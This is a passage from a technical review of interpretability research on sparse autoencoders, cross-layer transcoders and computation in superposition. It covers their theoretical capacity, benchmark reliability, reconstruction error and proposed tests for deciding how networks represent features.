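The theoretical case for joint construction starts from how much a network can compute in superposition. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, describe how to fit many small networks into one large network that has too few neurons to give each its own. Let there be $T$ small networks with $n$ parameters each, and let at most $k$ of them receive an input at once. The large network then needs a number of parameters of the order of

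$$N \approx k\,T\,n$$

up to logarithmic factors.

The construction gives each small network a random subspace of the large network's residual stream. These subspaces overlap slightly, so every active network adds some noise to the others. The construction also copies each neuron of a small network onto many neurons of the large network, which other small networks share. When two active networks use the same neuron, its value is wrong, but the average over all the copies is still nearly correct.

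For example, suppose the large network has 10,000 neurons per layer and a 10,000-dimensional residual stream, each small network has 10 neurons per layer and a 10-dimensional residual stream, and 10 small networks are active at once. The large network could hold 1,000 small networks if they shared no neurons or dimensions. The construction fits about 100,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Bushnaq and Mendel align the layers of the small networks with those of the large one, but they say this is only for convenience. If the large network is deeper, the copies of one small neuron could be spread over several of its layers, and anyone looking at a single layer might see "half-computed nonsense". This would be true joint construction, because each copy works from the same inputs and needs nothing from the others. It would be useful because a circuit with few steps could use spare neurons in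 any layer, as long as each step finishes before the next begins. However, they only mention this possibility, and their error calculation covers only the aligned version.

The construction also assumes that the small networks tolerate some noise, that few of them are active together, and that their activity is uncorrelated. The result holds in the limit of very large networks. The original calculation underestimated how noise builds up from layer to layer, but a corrected version kept the main conclusions. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the corrected version with hand-written weights and found that it worked when $T(d/D)^2$ was below 0.004, where $T$ is the number of small networks and $d$ and $D$ are the widths of the small and large networks. Superposition requires $Td$ to exceed $D$, so the construction can use superposition only if the large network is more than 250 times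 as wide as each small one. This left little room for superposition in networks that fit on a laptop.

Earlier work reached a similar conclusion for logical circuits. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network of width $d$ can imitate a sparse circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$ if some of its layers correct errors. A network with 10,000 neurons per layer could therefore imitate a circuit about a million wide. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that such constructions generally need sparse weights to limit interference, and Shi and colleagues found no guarantee that ordinary training leads to any of these constructions. They therefore show that networks could build features across layers, but not that trained networks do. The closest evidence that trained networks do comes from a toy network, in which APD recovered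 mechanisms that used neurons in two MLPs.

### The argument from scaling laws

Katta (2024) argues in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* that superposition within single layers can't fully explain how models represent features. A language model's performance depends mainly on its number of parameters and only weakly on its shape. By the usual approximation, width squared times depth, a model with 16 layers of width 1,000 and a model with 4 layers of width 2,000 both have 16 million parameters. But the first has 16,000 neurons and the second 8,000, counting one neuron per dimension, as Katta does.

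If the two models perform equally well after training on the same data, Katta assumes that they have learned the same features. With 160,000 features spread evenly over the layers, the deep model stores 10 per neuron and the wide model 20. But the number of features that a layer can store per neuron depends on how rare they are. If each feature is active with probability $p$, the limit from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, is about

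$$\frac{1}{p\,\log(1/p)}$$

Rarity is a property of the data, so it is the same for both models. Katta concludes that either the theory of superposition within layers is incomplete or the two models learn different features.

Features that span layers don't automatically solve this. If their number grew in proportion to the total number of neurons, the wide model would still have room for only half as many as the other model. Katta therefore argues that the number of features must grow faster than linearly. More precisely, it must grow faster than linearly with width, because a count that rose only with the total number of neurons would differ between the two models. Capacity proportional to width squared in each layer would work.

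In Bushnaq and Mendel's construction, the number of small networks that fit, $T$, grows with the square of the width when the number active at once, $k$, is fixed. Katta instead assumes that each feature is active a fixed share $p$ of the time, so a larger collection has more features active at once. Substituting $k = pT$ into the formula makes $T$ grow only in proportion to the width, so the construction does not solve the problem under Katta's assumption.

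The argument's weakest point is its assumption that each layer stores as many features as it can. If each feature were active once in a thousand tokens, the limit would be about 145 features per neuron, ignoring constants. Both models would be far below that, and the wide one could store 20 per neuron. Katta also counts each feature in only one layer, although the residual stream carries features through many. In addition, two models can perform equally well without having the same features. So scaling laws are at most weak evidence that layers build features jointly.

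A firmer argument would need a limit on how many features several layers can represent jointly, and Shi and colleagues found no published one. Adding up the layers' widths wouldn't give this limit, because activations in different layers can depend on each other. For example, two layers of width 1,000 with identical activations provide only 1,000 dimensions together. The limit would have to account for these dependencies and specify whether a decoder receives all the layers at once or only what one layer passes to the next.

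### Cross-layer transcoders that skip steps

Anthropic designed the cross-layer transcoder to merge copies of a feature that appear in different layers. Lange and colleagues argue that its training also rewards it for merging steps that the network performs one after another.

They wrote the weights of a small network by hand so that its steps were known. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and reports whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first MLP computes

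$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

One of $e$ and $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of $g$ and $h$ is 1 if the two values in the other pair differ. The second MLP computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if the values differ within both pairs.

A cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer reproduced both MLPs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer latents. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table. Four of them activated on the four inputs with a positive answer and wrote that answer directly into the second MLP's output. In the real network, cutting the link between the two MLPs destroys the answer, so the layers do not build it jointly. Transcoders trained separately on each layer also reproduced both MLPs perfectly, and their second-layer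 latents read the intermediate values.

The incentive comes from the sparsity penalty, which rises little when an active latent writes to more layers. Letting an early latent also write a later result therefore usually adds less to the penalty than activating a new latent at the later layer.

Lange and colleagues found signs of the same tendency in language models. Their cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, almost all of the contribution to the predicted token came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but it built up steadily with depth with per-layer transcoders.

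The two methods can also lead to different conclusions about a model. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". On Gemma, per-layer transcoders found latents in late layers for lists of present-tense verbs. These combined with latents for forms of "sell". The verb latents activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb latents, which suggested pure memorisation. This comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2 because it used published transcoders from different teams.

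One reader of the original post objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying the toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1. With $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, for example, the real network outputs 2 although $c$ and $d$ are equal, and there is no reason to expect the same from a lookup table fitted to the 16 original cases. Lange liked the test but replied that two circuits could agree on every input and still work differently. Another reader thought the transcoder had simply missed one feature in the licence example. Lange answered that the loss makes such omissions systematic, and that more case studies were under way. He also said he couldn't explain why cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised text, which a lookup table should handle most easily.

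Lange and colleagues think the most promising fix is a penalty that adds up the decoder lengths in each layer separately. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were distributed over layers. This may be because Anthropic's penalty levels off for strongly active latents, so extra length adds little to the penalty however one measures it. Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. Training would also take less compute, but the dictionary would miss features that span more layers.

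Per-layer transcoders can go wrong too, so they aren't a safe standard of comparison. A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread studies how a transcoder's mechanism can diverge from the original's, using a one-layer network that computes absolute values. Lange and colleagues accept that Gemma may recall the licence through a shallow lookup, in which case the intermediate steps in the per-layer transcoders don't exist in the model. The cut described earlier could help decide this. The verb latents they steered are at layers 22 and 25, so a researcher could keep the outputs of the middle MLPs from reaching those layers and check whether the layers still favour the present tense. If they do, the shortcut in the cross-layer graph is probably real.

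## Whether current scores can decide between the views

Cutting the connection between two layers tests one circuit at a time. To compare whole dictionaries, researchers usually use average scores, and they justify new designs by showing that they score higher. A score can help decide between the four views only if it rises as a dictionary gets closer to the network's own features and falls when the directions are arbitrary. It must also vary less between repeated runs than between the dictionaries being compared.

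Four scores are in common use:

- Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary rebuilds.
- Automated interpretability measures how well a language model can predict when a latent is active from a short description of it.
- Sparse probing measures how well a classifier recognises a concept, such as a text's language, from one or a few latents.
- Causal editing measures whether changing some latents changes one fact in the model's answer and leaves others alone, for example moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French.

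### Good scores from random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested explained variance on data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each input from about 20 of them. Their dictionaries had exactly 3,200 latents and the right average L0, which nobody knows for a real network.

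When all features were equally common, a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK dictionary explained about two thirds of the variance but had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and nested dictionaries did about as badly. When feature frequencies ranged from one input in 16 to one in about 300,000, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all common ones. Dictionaries with the same explained variance can therefore differ greatly in how many true features they recover.

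The test is hard because, by the compressed-sensing limit in Katta's argument, 100 dimensions can hold about 3,150 features this rare, ignoring constants. But TopK succeeds, so training can find the directions. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK allows fewer alternative solutions because it strictly limits how many features can be active on each input.

For real activations, they compared trained dictionaries with three baselines that keep one part at or near its random starting values and train the rest:

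- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions.
- A soft-frozen decoder may move each direction, but only while its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Random guessing would score 0.5 on probing.

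| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. But no single baseline nearly matched the trained dictionary on every metric. The frozen decoder nearly matched it on one-latent probing, and the soft-frozen decoder matched it on editing. Across three layers in two models, trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

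Which part stayed random also matters. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. The frozen-decoder model's good probing score therefore shows that probing doesn't test the decoder directions. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test, yet about 30% of the latents still scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

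The soft-frozen constraint is looser than it sounds. If $\mathbf{r}$ is a latent's starting direction and $\mathbf{g}$ is the direction of a feature perpendicular to it, the latent can move to

$$0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{g}$$

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen dictionary can learn a lot about the features. The editing score fell to 0.55 with a fully frozen decoder, so the near-tie on editing is weak evidence that random directions are good enough.

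More demanding tasks do separate trained dictionaries from those with a random decoder. Makelov and colleagues tried to switch GPT-2 small's answer by changing only a few latents, and Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary with a random decoder did much worse at this task than trained ones.

### Noise and wrong rankings

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Two of them measure how cleanly a researcher can remove a concept. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers set the latents most associated with gender to zero. Targeted probe perturbation sets the latents for one class to zero and measures whether this harms the classifier for that class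 more than the classifiers for other classes.

To measure noise, Chanin scored the same published Gemma dictionary five times with different random seeds. The last column of the table gives the smallest score difference between two dictionaries, each evaluated once, that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
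| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the five-dataset version of probing and found a gap of about 0.03 between the trained dictionary and the frozen decoder, which is too small to detect with one evaluation of each. Averaging over three runs helps, but the two may appear tied partly because the score is imprecise.

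The two removal scores can rank dictionaries in the wrong order, which is a worse problem than noise. With 500 latents set to zero, both scores fell as dictionaries trained for longer, as if training made the dictionaries worse. Chanin also trained 35 dictionaries on synthetic data with 16,384 known features and compared them with an ideal dictionary that contained 4,096 of the true directions and their exact activations. Spurious correlation removal, at its standard setting of 10 latents, ranked the ideal dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, its rank correlation with the true quality of the directions was −0.64. The audit recommends against using either score.

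Sparse probing agreed better with the ground truth but couldn't distinguish good dictionaries from very good ones. At the standard setting of 16 latents, nearly every dictionary recognised single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between a dictionary's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The synthetic data couldn't test automated interpretability or causal editing, because these need real text or a real language model.

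Small improvements are especially hard to detect. In a comparison of four variants of the nested dictionary, each trained from three random starts, only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different variant scored best for each random start. This weakens claims, based on a single run, that a small fix to the training objective helps. The evidence for nested dictionaries themselves is stronger, since Shi and colleagues note that they still do well on absorption, which the audit didn't cover, and on one score that passed the audit.

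A score that passes this audit may still not be useful for comparing the views. Every feature in the synthetic data is a single direction at a single layer, so agreement with these known features doesn't show that the score would rank dictionaries correctly if the true features were circles.

### Rebuilding activations and preserving behaviour

Explained variance was among the most precise measures in the audit, but it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not the network uses that variation. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and later layers use only the second. A dictionary that reconstructs only the second coordinate keeps everything those layers use but explains just 1% of the variance, while one that reconstructs only the first explains 99%.

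Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the training target for this reason. They insert the dictionary's reconstruction at layer $l$ of GPT-2 small, run the rest of the network, and minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}}, \mathbf{y}) + \phi \sum_i f_i + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \|\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{k} - \mathbf{x}^{k}\|^2$$

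The first term compares the network's predicted probabilities with and without the dictionary, the second is the usual L1 penalty, and the third compares activations at the layers after $l$, out of $L$ layers in total. The loss has no reconstruction term for layer $l$ itself.

At layer 6, an ordinary dictionary needed about 69 active latents per token to keep the increase in prediction loss to about 0.145. The new dictionary had a slightly smaller increase with about 37. The clearest difference was at layer 10, where one region of a two-dimensional map of both dictionaries' latents contained 593 from the ordinary dictionary and only two from the new one. The latents in that region all pointed away from the direction in which the activations vary most.

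That direction has high variance mainly because of extreme activations at the first token of each text. To test whether it matters at later tokens, Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component along it with the component from another text. This changed the predicted probabilities less than the same replacement did for any other of the 30 highest-variance directions. Hundreds of the ordinary dictionary's latents were therefore helping to reconstruct a difference that has almost no effect on the network's predictions.

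The results also suggest that some splitting helps reconstruction more than prediction. The ordinary dictionary had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "goes by", while the new one had latents that covered a broader range of contexts. But this comparison used hand-picked groups.

Preserving the output isn't enough either. When Braun and colleagues left out the third term, the dictionary needed only about 28 active latents, but the later activations differed much more from the original ones, and two training runs produced quite different latents. The network could evidently reach similar predictions through different intermediate computations. Adding the third term made the latents reproducible again, although training still took two to three and a half times as long as for an ordinary dictionary.

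More recent work has also found large effects from small parts of an activation. Shi and colleagues describe a report in which Gurnee and colleagues isolated the part of a concept's vector to which a model's word predictions are most sensitive. This part typically held 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the same part of another concept's vector brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. Nobody appears to have replicated the result, which comes from proprietary models.

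### What dictionaries leave out

If dictionaries use the wrong kind of unit, their reconstruction errors might show it. Olah used "dark matter" for features too rare to find, but Engels and colleagues use the term for everything in an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues report that a linear map trained to predict this error vector from the activation explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, averaged over coordinates, depending on the dictionary. A similar regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared size of the error. Wide dictionaries also reconstructed activations poorly in largely the same contexts as narrow ones.

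Predictable errors may look like evidence of structure that a dictionary can't represent, but a few missing single directions would produce them too. If a feature's direction $\mathbf{g}$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to all others, and the dictionary has no latent for it, the error is

$$(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{g}$$

A linear map predicts this perfectly.

By contrast, the error from a tiled circle is almost entirely unpredictable by a linear map. In the earlier example with 32 latents, the best linear map predicts only about 0.3% of it. Curved features are therefore more likely to contribute to the unpredictable part of the error, but so is an encoder that activates the wrong latents. As dictionaries grew wider at a fixed L0, the unpredictable part stayed about the same, whereas the error on a tiled circle would shrink quickly.

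The total error also seems to level off. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI needed a constant term to fit how the error falls with width. For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance for a dictionary with $n$ latents as

$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

By this formula, 16,384 latents leave about 31% of the variance unexplained and a million leave about 22%. No width would bring this below 18.6%, but that limit is extrapolated beyond the measured widths.

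Gao and colleagues suggest that part of each activation is unstructured noise. They support this with dictionaries trained on random noise, whose error fell with an exponent of only about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 activations. Engels and colleagues propose a dense component, one that is present on most inputs and spread over many dimensions. Tiling could produce a similar error curve, because the slow fall in loss that Michaud and colleagues measured on hollow spheres would be hard to distinguish from a constant over a limited range of widths. A long tail of rare single directions would also make the error fall slowly.

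Marks and colleagues tested whether a model depends on what its dictionaries leave out. Shi and colleagues report that this work traced how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects, and that circuits of about 100 latents explained most of the behaviour. The circuits also contained error nodes, which represent the part of the activations that the dictionaries fail to reconstruct. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the missing part contains something the model uses. A large share of the influence in attribution graphs also passes through error nodes.

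This result doesn't show what is missing, because an error node is a single vector that combines every possible cause of error. Removing it removes missed single directions, pieces of manifolds, dense structure and the L1 penalty's shrinkage together. The errors are even weaker evidence about whether features span layers. A dictionary at one layer only has to reconstruct the part of a feature present there, so it can have zero error while missing what other layers contribute.

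### Tests that could decide

The most direct test uses features that the researcher already knows. So far, most teams have built synthetic data around their own view. Korznikov et al. and Chanin used single directions, Fel et al. used lines and manifolds, and tests of parameter decomposition used small networks with separate mechanisms. A fairer test would put single directions, circles and jointly built features into one network and run all four kinds of method on it, without telling the researchers running them the right block sizes or which layers matter.

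Networks that play board games are a useful step towards this because the position of every piece is known but training determines how the network represents it. Shi and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues reconstructed chess positions from dictionary latents. The best dictionaries scored 0.85, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.01 for dictionaries trained on an untrained network. Surface patterns can inflate such scores. At an early layer, excluding pieces still on their starting squares lowered the dictionaries' score from 0.52 to 0.01.

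A latent can have the right direction but fail to activate when its feature is present. In a toy study by Bal that Shi and colleagues cite, dictionaries contained close matches for 22 known features. In a well-trained dictionary, the matching latents for two of these features never activated when the feature was present. In a degraded dictionary, this happened for up to 17 features. A test with known features should therefore check activations as well as directions.

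Causal tests in real networks would have to compare parts with wholes, for example by swapping one split latent for another, moving a whole circular feature at once, or cutting the link between two layers. Each view predicts a different result. The work on end-to-end dictionaries shows that such tests should also check later activations, because a network can produce the right output through different computations in later layers.

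Stability across widths and random starts is a weaker test, because the training objective can produce the same artefact in every run. Researchers should test the stability of whole subspaces as well as single latents.

Comparing methods at equal total description length would prevent one from scoring better just because it has more parameters. For example, a latent that writes to 18 layers would count as 18 decoder vectors. The methods also need a common target, such as the network's predictions on a fixed set of texts, because a parameter decomposition describes weights while an SAE describes activations.

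The table shows each view's results so far. The entries in a column come from different networks and different versions of the test, so they can't be used to rank the views. A dash means none of the studies discussed here gives a result.

| View | Known features | Parts and wholes | Width and random start | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single directions | Mixed: 7% to 43% recovered when frequencies vary | Partly passed: small edits work better than with a random decoder | Mixed: 50% to 81% of GPT-2 latents stable across starts | Longer than blocks on DINOv3 |
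| Several dimensions | Mostly passed, but blocks split some features | Passed for character counts, open for weekdays | Mixed: splits differ between starts | Shorter on DINOv3, but with more directions |
| Several layers | Failed: cross-layer transcoder skipped a step in a hand-written network | Partly passed: predicted and real effects correlate at 0.72 | Failed on width: latents became more specific | — |
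| Weight components | Mostly passed on toy networks | Failed: some removals of "unimportant" parts ruin the output | Passed on width, varied with the start in toy networks | — |
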